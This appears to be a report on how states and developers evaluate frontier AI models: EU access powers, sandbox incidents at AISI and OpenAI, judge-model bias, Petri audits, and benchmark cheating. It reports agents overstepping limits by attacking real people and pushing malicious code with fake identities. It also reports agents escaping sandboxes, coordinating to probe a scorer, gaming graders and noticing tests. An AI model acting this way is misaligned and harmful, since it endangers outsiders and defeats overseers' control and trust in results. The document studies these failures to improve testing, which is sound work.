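The EU has been able to demand access since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the EU's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if a company's documents are not enough to show whether the company is obeying the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models. The European Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

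The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) then set more detailed rules. The Commission can ask for a model's trained parameters, its source code and access to the computers that host it. It can request anything the company's own employees can use, as long as the request is appropriate to the purpose of the test. It can also set minimum connection speeds, because a slow connection could make a test with a budget of 50 million tokens impractical.

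The Commission can also require a company to stop recording what the testers do. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* had already asked for guarantees against logging. The Commission's order would not let the testers see whether the company had complied, but a company that broke it would risk a fine as well as its reputation. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, gives the maximum fine under the Act as 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

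On paper, these powers give the EU better access than CAISI or AISI has by agreement, but the Commission is likely to start by requesting information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the power to demand information the foundation of the system and says the Commission can test models directly if that information is insufficient. On 6 December 2026, the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had hacked other companies. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month.

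The power also suits investigations better than routine checks before every release. The Commission has to consult a board of member states' representatives, state its reasons and set a deadline before it gets access. A company may also object to the experts the Commission appoints. A developer that releases a new model every few months could replace the model under investigation before the testers finish.

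### How long testers get

Testers often have very little time. Charnock and colleagues found from Anthropic's own reports that outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most models. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

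In a week, a team can run its existing tests, try some better prompts and find obvious problems. It usually cannot design a new test, build a scaffold suited to the model or repeat runs that failed for technical reasons. If the first results are surprising, the team may not have time to find out why. A short test is therefore more likely to understate a model's abilities than to overstate them.

IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* argues that CAISI, Apollo Research and METR all lack the time and access they need for rigorous tests. CAISI's access to models without safeguards suggests that its access is better in some respects than the paper argues, but NIST did not specify in its announcement how long CAISI had with each model.

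Besides causing delay, a longer testing period can make the tested copy differ from the released one, because the developer may keep improving the model for the whole four weeks. AISI has considered doing most of its work on an earlier "proxy" model that closely resembles the final version. The results from Mythos Preview suggest that this approach would need at least a short second round of testing on the final model. Preparing the harness on the proxy would still save time, since the team could find broken tasks and choose a token budget before the final copy arrived.

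### Can a state harness match a developer's?

A state institute can come close to a model's best performance on hacking tasks, because these tasks have clear signs of success and the institute can write its own scaffold and buy enough tokens. AISI's work on token budgets is more thorough than many companies' published tests, although McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods and describe their results as a lower limit. A company that had spent months tuning a scaffold to its own model might get better results.

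The institute would need a near-final copy of the model without safeguards, access to its full reasoning, a fast and reliable connection, and probably several weeks. With only the public version and a few days, even an excellent team could miss a dangerous ability.

To check how close the institute had come to the model's best performance, the company and the institute could separately run the same tasks, perhaps some that the institute was about to retire and no longer needed to keep secret. If the company's score were much higher, the institute's results on its secret tasks would probably be too low as well, and the company could share its prompts or scaffold. Similar scores would make those results more believable, though both teams could have missed the same technique.

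A state institute is much further behind on questions about how training shaped a model's behaviour. It would need the training records, intermediate copies of the model and people who understand them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) divide outside scrutiny into four levels, based largely on how much an auditor can verify without taking the company's word. They put the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. They also doubt that society should rely on governments alone for the necessary expertise and speed, and would prefer a range of private auditors.

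However, those auditors would need the same access, and most could not use classified information. A company may have no comparable harness for weapons tests that depend on such information. The practical choice is then between a government test with good access to the model and a weaker company test.

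## Isolating tests of dangerous abilities

The conditions that bring out a model's best performance can also make a test dangerous. To measure hacking ability, testers switch off the developer's safeguards, give the agent real tools and let it work for a long time. In July 2026, agents in two such tests, one run by AISI and one by OpenAI, attacked real people and organisations.

### What a sandbox has to do

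A chatbot that only answers questions can do little damage during a test, but an agent can do more because it can run code. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that the sandbox limits the agent's access to outside systems. The sandbox also has to protect the tester's network, the scorer and the records of the run. When many agents work at once, it has to keep them apart so they can't pool what they learn.

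Information can leak into a sandbox even if no agent gets out. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment on its research platform with an agent called OpenClaw. From inside a sandbox, OpenClaw identified the institute by name, inferred who a human operator was and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research activity.

How much isolation a test needs depends on what the agent could do outside it. School arithmetic problems need no sandbox, and a container without internet access is probably enough for a simple coding exercise. A hacking test with the model's safeguards off needs separate machines, a restricted network and live monitoring. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, a government intelligence and cyber security agency, covers these riskier tests. The directorate advises testers to work out beforehand how an agent could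 misuse its tools, permissions or network access, to issue credentials that expire quickly, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. It warns against relying only on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards.

### Why testers let agents online

AISI used to adapt public capture-the-flag challenges for its hacking tests. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented the monitoring that a real attacker has to avoid. The institute therefore began building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with a realistic layout, several operating systems and defensive tools.

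A human attacker can download software and look things up. An agent tested without internet access may fail because it lacks a program the attacker could get in a minute, and its score would then understate the danger. Testers can install the likely tools in advance, but they have to guess what the agent will need. Allowing access to a few approved sites, as CAISI does, requires less guesswork but gives the agent more systems to misuse. AISI gave its agents access to the open internet. OpenAI blocked direct access but let agents install software through an internal service.

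### AISI's incident

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation that compared an existing cyber range with a new one. Seven models made 122 attempts in total, each at a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. In 10 of those attempts, between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. They came from nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Nine in 43 is about one in five, but this is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used.

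In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledged that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

The virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, and no agent broke out of the sandbox. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, a risk it had judged acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But agents misbehaved in other runs where they had all the instructions they needed, so the prompt only partly explains what happened. AISI had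 not specifically told them to leave outsiders alone.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team received an alert about data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. By then the behaviour had been going on for up to three days. The alert came from general security monitoring; AISI had no live monitoring designed for the evaluation.

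AISI notified GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and warn the users the agents had contacted. AISI published its findings and a longer technical report on 4 August.

The institute also paused its riskiest hacking tests. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume, after work supported by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, and network controls limit what it can reach. Live monitoring can flag or block actions outside the task. Test designers now assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, and they check that each task has a solution within the rules.

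Britain therefore went about two months without its most demanding hacking tests. In the meantime, AISI used simulations to look for similar behaviour in GPT-6 Astra.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In theory, OpenAI's sandbox was stricter than AISI's. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which each agent was meant to work alone and offline. The agents found flaws in the internal service for installing software. They used the service to exchange messages and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

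METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. An unreleased research model drove most of the attack, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

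Tasks with no apparent solution also contributed. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct flags without doing the tasks, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how they had obtained the flags.

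OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and others getting online without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity caused an outage in the shared service. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, but agents were online again by the next day.

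The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. When it made the attack public on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent was responsible but not which model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face's announcement the next day. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July.

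OpenAI had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they let the test continue after the June alert.

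OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Staff should pause the activity after an alert of the highest severity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes new offline environments that the company's strongest models tried to break out of. They found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. Testers have to repeat this exercise because a sandbox that contains one generation of models may not contain the next.

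### Detection, disclosure and outside review

| | AISI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| From start of main attack to the alert that led the tester to stop its tests | Up to 3 days | 8 days, by which time Hugging Face had already stopped the attack |
| From that alert to stopping the tests | Within an hour | About a day |
| From that alert to public disclosure | 7 days | 2 days |
| Who stopped the most serious attempt | A software maintainer | Hugging Face's security team |

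AISI did better than OpenAI on detection and containment, although it had far fewer runs to watch. OpenAI disclosed sooner, but Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was looking for the source. AISI and OpenAI both eventually published detailed, unflattering accounts of their own conduct.

The outside review of OpenAI's incident was useful but narrow. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents during training, the attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's handling of the investigation. The reviewers could therefore explain much of what the agents did, but not why staff had let the test continue in June.

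OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the review. METR says its report notes any removal that was important to the conclusions. But it also acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. METR has since called for deeper investigations into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would need to search a model's training data for similar behaviour and, ideally, test what happens when parts of that data are removed.

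AISI said in August that it intended to work with METR on an independent review, whose scope they had not yet settled. In October, AISI (2026) and Anthropic published separate analyses of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. Neither was disinterested, since AISI had built the test and Anthropic had built the model.

### Who answers for the harm?

In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). AISI's incident report does not discuss legal liability, although GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service.

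If the maintainer had accepted the malicious code, the project's users might have wanted compensation, and it is not obvious who should have paid. AISI chose to connect the agents to the internet. Anthropic supplied a model that would attack strangers, with its cyber safeguards disabled for the test. AISI seems more responsible, because it controlled the network and could stop the run. But the threat of a lawsuit might deter a public body less than a company, since taxpayers would cover the damages.

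Using contractors makes isolating tests even harder. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had put them online. Anthropic found the cases by searching old transcripts, and did not find one from January 2026 until August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to a failure of operational security, and says the company has developed practices for outside evaluators.

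A developer and a tester could settle much of this in a contract before a test begins, including who controls the network, who can stop a run, who notifies victims and who pays for any damage. People outside the test, such as the open-source maintainer, never agreed to take part, so they should be able to seek compensation without first working out which organisation made the mistake.

### Are governments or developers better at containment?

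These incidents are too few and too different to show which kind of organisation is more competent. AISI's evaluation had 122 runs, while OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI's failure was partly due to poor communication, because the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board their colleagues had already seen. AISI's failure was mainly due to a poor decision about internet access.

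That decision is hard to excuse given the timing. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July and named GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models involved. Four days later, AISI's agents began acting against outsiders in an evaluation that included the same model with open internet access. AISI had published a benchmark for sandbox escapes in March, so it had plenty of expertise in containment, but it had used that expertise more to protect its own systems than to protect everyone else's.

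A developer can inspect a model's full reasoning, restrict access to it and change its training, while a state institute can call on the national cyber security agency. AISI's report mentions no such help before the incident, however. Since then, both organisations have adopted similar measures, including tighter network controls and live monitoring. The quality of those measures probably matters more than who builds them, and someone outside the team running the test should try to defeat them.

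Smaller testers would struggle to do all this. AISI had a security team that could respond to an alert within minutes, while a university group might have nobody on duty at the weekend. For the most dangerous tests, such a group could write the tasks and let an organisation with better-isolated computers run them.

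## Scoring answers and reading transcripts

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI would score their work. A scorer can pass a useless answer or fail a correct one, and the likely mistakes depend on whether scoring relies on a stored answer, a program, a person or another model.

### Scorers and their mistakes

Exact match compares an answer with a stored string, as in the flag test. It tends to reject correct answers that are worded unexpectedly, such as "wolfram" for tungsten. A lucky guess rarely passes when the string is long and arbitrary. CAISI found that agents often guessed at the flags in Cybench and never got one right. But a matching flag doesn't show how the agent obtained it.

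A program test checks what the answer does. After a software repair, the harness runs the changed code, and after a simulated attack, it checks the state of the target server. Mistakes arise when the test checks something slightly different from what the builder meant to measure. *CVE-Bench v2.0* describes a fix to two CVE-Bench tasks in which the scorer had counted a failed login as a success. Program tests can also be too strict, like the ones in SWE-bench Verified that rejected correct repairs.

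Human experts can recognise a good answer that nobody anticipated, but they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), three language researchers compared 400 pairs of answers, choosing the better one or calling a tie. One failed quality checks set in advance. The other two agreed on 66.5% of the pairs, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

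Judge models are much cheaper and can mark open-ended answers, but irrelevant features can affect their verdicts. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, their judge models picked a different winner in 55.4% of pairs. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) found that doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in a ranking of eight, though some of the longer answers may have deserved their higher rank.

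### Do judge models favour their own maker?

Ansari and colleagues gave eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family, 620 questions that American doctors had asked in their work. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. The researchers measured self-preference like this:

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

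If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the self-preference is +2. Every judge ranks the same answer, so a model doesn't look biased just because it writes better answers.

All eight models favoured themselves, by an average of 1.22 places, ranging from 0.32 for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Hiding the names did not help. When the researchers revealed them for 200 of the questions, average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, so the judges were probably responding to something in the writing itself. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show whose rankings were closer to expert opinion.

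Awuni and colleagues tested for the same effect between models of the same family. They used four older families of open-weight models, and no judge marked its own answers. Each family's judge favoured that family's answers by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than the other judges did. The comparison with other judges matters because the families' answers differed in quality. The Qwen judge favoured Qwen's answers over other families' by 16 points, but Qwen's answers were also the strongest. Comparing different judges on the same answers reduced the figure to 7.6 points. The same correction raised the figure for Yi, the weakest family, from almost zero to 7.6. Much of the effect seems to come from familiarity, because judges tended to prefer text they could easily predict.

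*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, however, found no strong pattern when it checked whether individual judges reported fewer failures for their own families. The marking method may explain the difference. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers. A judge model may therefore seem fair when it awards points but still favour its own answers when it compares them with others.

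A tester comparing several companies' models should check judge models against human grades, as the international network advises, and also use judges from more than one company. It is difficult to find a judge unrelated to the models being tested, because the companies that make those models also make many of the best judges. By default, Inspect uses a model to grade its own answers, which is convenient for trying out a test but unsuitable for a published comparison.

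### How Petri works

Testers rely heavily on judge models when they study behaviour such as deception, because there is no fixed answer to match. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates much of this work with three models: an auditor, a target and a judge.

The tester first writes a seed, a short description of the situation to explore. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, the target works for a fictional organisation and has to summarise documents for a meeting, and the documents include evidence of wrongdoing. The auditor model turns the seed into a full situation by writing the target's standing instructions, playing the user, inventing tools and making up a result whenever the target calls one. If the target tries to email a regulator, the auditor can supply a delivery notice even though no email is sent.

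The target, the model under test, responds as it would to a real user. If it refuses, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. The default limit is 30 turns. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores the target from 1 to 10 on up to 38 aspects of behaviour, such as flattery or awareness of being tested. It must cite particular messages to justify each score, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

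Because a seed is only text, a tester can change one detail and run the scenario again. In the wrongdoing scenario, models were much less likely to report the organisation when their instructions gave them less freedom to act. Some tried to report it even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suspected these models were partly following a familiar story pattern.

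Petri's scores are better for comparing models than for estimating how often a behaviour occurs in real use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that the absolute numbers depend on how many seeds invite the behaviour, which is largely arbitrary. For that version, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each marked every transcript, which limits the influence of any one judge's self-preference. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 scored about equally well.

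### When the model notices the test

A model that detects a test may look safer than it is. This complicated Petri's first results, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly better than GPT-5 on overall misbehaviour, but its outputs also tended to include speculation about whether it was being tested.

Petri 2.0 added a filter that flags implausible-seeming auditor messages for rewriting. Anthropic also edited the seeds, adding specific names and places and removing phrases that implied nobody was watching. Together, these changes reduced how often Claude models recognised the test by a median of 47.3%, counting only suspicions expressed in the models' text.

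In more realistic tests, several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, but Anthropic's reading of the transcripts suggested that some had simply missed the opportunity, which came later and among more routine material than before. A tester looking only at the scores might have concluded that the models had become more cautious.

Some clues that a model is being tested are part of the test itself. To find out whether a model abuses unusual authority, a tester has to give it that authority, which may look suspicious.

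Petri 3.0 addresses the artificial test environment. Anthropic says the redesign separates the auditor from the target, so testers can change one without changing the other. An add-on called Dish runs the target in the scaffold that customers use, with its real instructions and tools, so the auditor has less to invent. Meridian Labs built Dish with AISI's red team. The new version also works with Bloom, an Anthropic tool for studying a single behaviour in depth. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs.

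Real materials make the simulations more convincing. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor instructions, tool descriptions and code from actual deployments. The average score on their measure of how well a simulated transcript passes for a real one rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which models cheated on the coding tasks did not change significantly, so the less realistic tests may have been roughly accurate for that behaviour.

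### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

After its agents attacked outsiders in July 2026, AISI wanted to find out whether newer models would do the same, but without giving them internet access. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) used an internal version of Petri. A supply-chain attack inserts malicious code into software that the target uses.

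A model wrote 100 scenarios for the study. Each put the target in a difficult hacking challenge where earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Most runs started from a summary of work already done, so AISI could imitate the late stages of a long run without running the early ones. Claude Opus 5 played the auditor in most runs, and models made up all the tool results. AISI ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off.

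GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra also created false identities and first made harmless contributions to win a maintainer's trust. Many runs ended while the model was still trying and failing to open a fake account, so a larger budget might have raised these rates. AISI ran GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios, so its zero is less certain.

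Clearer instructions prevented most of the attacks, but not all of them. AISI took the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most in early testing and added a sentence to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49.

One of Inspect's defaults also affected the result. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The harness always sent Inspect's default reply, which told Astra to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs Astra treated this as approval. The reply is realistic for an unattended agent, but the study can't show what Astra would have done if a person had refused.

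The main uncertainty is whether Astra recognised the situation as artificial. It sometimes gave this as a reason for attacking, so awareness of a test may have made its behaviour worse. Astra also seems to have raised the possibility more often than the older models, which could explain part of the increase. Souly and colleagues doubt that this excuses the model. Astra sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and some of the evidence it gave for a simulation was wrong. In one run it cited a code as suspicious for having 63 characters, but the code had the correct 64.

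OpenAI reported that its own alignment tests showed Astra to be less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both findings could be correct, because OpenAI was describing a range of tests, while AISI had built scenarios around one kind of misconduct that it had recently seen. Someone deciding whether to use Astra for unattended hacking tests should probably give more weight to AISI's result, and someone choosing an office assistant could reasonably give more weight to OpenAI's.

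The study also shows how useful a developer's tool can be to a government. AISI added tools that helped the auditor avoid technical mistakes, and told it to redo a result when the target spotted an error. AISI then used model graders and read the transcripts itself to check that the prompts had not encouraged the attacks. The check was especially worthwhile because one developer's model was creating the situations for testing a competitor's.

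### Marks without the work

Agents can also break the rules in ways that raise their scores. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes CAISI's search through its old transcripts for cheating, which they define as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it works in practice. The definition applies whether or not the model knew it was doing wrong, since the score is misleading either way.

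Besides looked-up answers, the search found what CAISI calls grader gaming, in which an agent satisfies the scorer without doing the task.

| Benchmark | What agents did | Successful cases found | Share of logs, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found the answer online | Three by GPT-5, one by o3 | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a later version of the code | Two by o3 | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Satisfied the tests without a proper repair | Five by o4-mini | 0.2% |
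| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version | Crashed the server without using the intended weakness | Several tasks, at least five models | 4.8% |

CAISI could not read every transcript by hand, so it had three models review each one. The reviewers received a list of known tricks, the official score and the intended solution. They had struggled to tell whether an agent had succeeded when they lacked the official score, and had flagged too many legitimate solutions when they lacked the intended one. Each reviewer gave a confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted cases that averaged at least 5. People then confirmed every successful case.

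Most of these rates are too low to change a ranking, but a rate of 4.8% could reverse a close one. Failed attempts were much more common. For example, several models edited the test files in SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the harness restores the files before scoring.

CAISI found that some of its own rules were partly to blame. Its CVE-Bench instructions had forbidden agents to look up any further information, even though CAISI considered it reasonable to download the target's source code, so an obedient model would have been at a disadvantage. CAISI now states more precisely what is allowed, and recommends that testers use a judge model to mark offending runs as failures where rule-breaking is common.

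AISI has since found attempted cheating in every model it checked. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models that had cheated called it wrong less than half the time when asked, and their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. So testers have to look at what the model did. It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. AISI saw no such trend, but CAISI's *Background* cites an experiment with deliberately impossible tasks in which more capable models generally cheated more.

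### Thirteen million tokens

Reading every transcript by hand becomes impractical as runs get longer. AISI and Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout to search transcripts systematically. Its users write scanners, which are small programs or model prompts that each look for one thing, such as a refusal or a call to a missing tool. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* advises reading some transcripts before designing a scanner, then checking a sample of the scanner's results against human judgement.

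Transect, which AISI released in October 2026, combines the results of several scanners in a timeline of the whole run. Some scanners extract recorded facts, such as the number of tokens used, and others use a judge model to label what the agent was doing. A reviewer can click from a label to the original messages.

Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, demonstrated it on a single run in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to produce a machine-learning research paper. The agent launched 79 sub-agents, exchanged messages with a human operator who helped with technical problems, and generated almost 13 million tokens. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take about 650 hours.

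The timeline began with a long stretch of setting up tools and permissions. The judge model labelled only two of the main agent's 580 outputs as forming hypotheses. Writing and reviewing the manuscript used roughly three-quarters of the tokens. The team could not confirm 18 of the finished paper's 46 references in public registries, compared with 4 of 69 in a human-written paper on the same problem. Some of the 18 may be real works missing from the registries.

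A single mark for the finished paper would have hidden all this. A low mark might mean that the agent had few ideas, or that it had spent much of its effort on permissions. A company hoping to automate research would respond differently to each. Long runs are also expensive, so testers can rarely repeat them often enough for chance to average out.

The labels need checking too. Claude Opus 4.7 both did the research and labelled the outputs. It gave the same research label in all five passes for 82% of outputs, but it could have made the same mistake each time. Each output received only one main label, so the labelling may have missed hypotheses that the agent formed while doing something else. Pilditch and colleagues note that they would need human labels to establish accuracy and had not collected any.

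### What outsiders need to check a score

Outsiders need the scorer's code to check a score, because a published description of CVE-Bench would probably not have mentioned that a failed login counted as a success. If the scorer is a judge model, they need its exact version and prompt, the order in which it saw the answers, and how often it agrees with people. Rerunning a judge on saved transcripts is usually much cheaper than repeating the test, so outsiders could easily try a judge from another company.

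They also need the transcripts, because some problems can't be found from the scores alone. People who submit results to the SWE-bench leaderboard share their transcripts, so when users discovered that agents could find later repairs in the software's history, others could check which scores this had affected. CAISI learned from other testers' transcripts that they had run the same benchmark without internet access, while CAISI had allowed access.

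Readers can only partly check AISI's Astra report in this way. It includes five randomly chosen starting situations and hand-picked excerpts of the model's reasoning. Readers can judge whether the scenarios seem fair, but they would need the full transcripts and the internal version of Petri to recount the 29%. If publishing those is too risky, AISI could show them to a few outside reviewers.

People should read some of the transcripts themselves, but a small sample won't reveal rare cheating. If 4.8% of runs contain it, a reviewer needs 61 random transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. At 0.2%, the reviewer needs about 1,500. A practical approach is to have models search every transcript, then have people read everything the models flag and a random selection of the rest, which gives some idea of what the models missed.

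## Conflicts of interest among developers and paid testers

A developer benefits when its model looks capable and safe, and a testing firm benefits when its customers come back. Either can mislead the public by withholding results, even if everything it publishes is true. Readers with the transcripts can find a score that an agent didn't earn, but they can't see tests that the company never published.

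### How an honest tester can mislead

A developer can affect how capable its model looks by choosing what to test. For example, the benchmarks DeepSeek chose made its V4 Pro model look much closer to the frontier than the ones CAISI chose.

A developer also decides how much effort to put into evaluating each model. When comparing products, it has good reason to spend weeks on the prompts for its own model and to run a competitor's on default settings. When testing its own model for dangerous abilities, it has less reason to raise the token budget or build a better scaffold, because a low score may spare it expensive safeguards.

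The decision to stop testing can matter as much. Suppose two models are equally good, and a tester compares them after each of ten equal batches of questions, stopping as soon as the difference passes the usual 5% test of statistical significance. About 19% of the time, the tester will report a difference that doesn't exist. A company can do something similar less formally if it looks for faults in the harness while its model's score seems too low and stops looking once the score seems right.

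The company then decides what to publish, and Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders can rarely tell whether it softened or withheld a bad result. If it wants an outside opinion, it can also choose a tester whose methods suit it, so Brundage's group proposes standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Kalkar and colleagues trace this influence to developers' control of the models, data and logs, which lets developers largely decide what is tested, who tests it, who pays and how the results are interpreted.

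### Publishing the best of ten

The effect of selective publication can be calculated. Suppose a company has ten variants of a model, and each would answer 70% of an endless supply of questions correctly. The company gives each variant its own set of 200 questions. Chance gives each score a standard error, s:

s = √(0.70 × 0.30 / 200) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 points

Some variants will be lucky and others unlucky. With ten independent errors of roughly normal shape, the largest is on average 1.54 times s above zero. The company publishes only the best score, which will be about 75% on average:

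70 + 1.54 × 3.2 ≈ 75

The published score is a real test result, but a customer who tried the winning variant on new questions should expect about 70%, because the extra five points were luck. If all ten variants had answered the same 200 questions, some of the luck would have been common to all of them, and the inflation would have been smaller.

The company could avoid the problem by publishing all ten scores, or by testing the winner again on fresh questions and publishing only the second result.

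### Meta's 27 variants on LMArena

LMArena runs a leaderboard, originally called Chatbot Arena, where anyone can type a prompt, read two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into scores. On the usual rating scale, an AI model with a 17-point lead should win about 52% of its contests, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled the contests between January and March 2025. They found 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. A company could test its variants under aliases, release the one it liked best and leave the other scores unpublished.

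To see how much this could help, the researchers entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling LMArena that the entries were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. It was right, because each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error of each score is about 11 points, and two identical models would differ by at least 17 points roughly a quarter of the time.

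But a company needs only ordinary noise to gain from picking its best score. With s at 11 points, equally good variants would give these results:

| Variants tested | Average excess of the best score | Excess when s is 11 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56s | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54s | 17 points |
| 27 | 2.00s | 22 points |
| 50 | 2.25s | 25 points |

These gains are modest, although 22 points could move a model past several others where scores are close. The larger figures in *The Leaderboard Illusion* are less reliable. Its summary of the simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the detailed account gives about 50 points from twenty. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula gives the same figure if s is about 5 points, which is plausible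 with that many votes.

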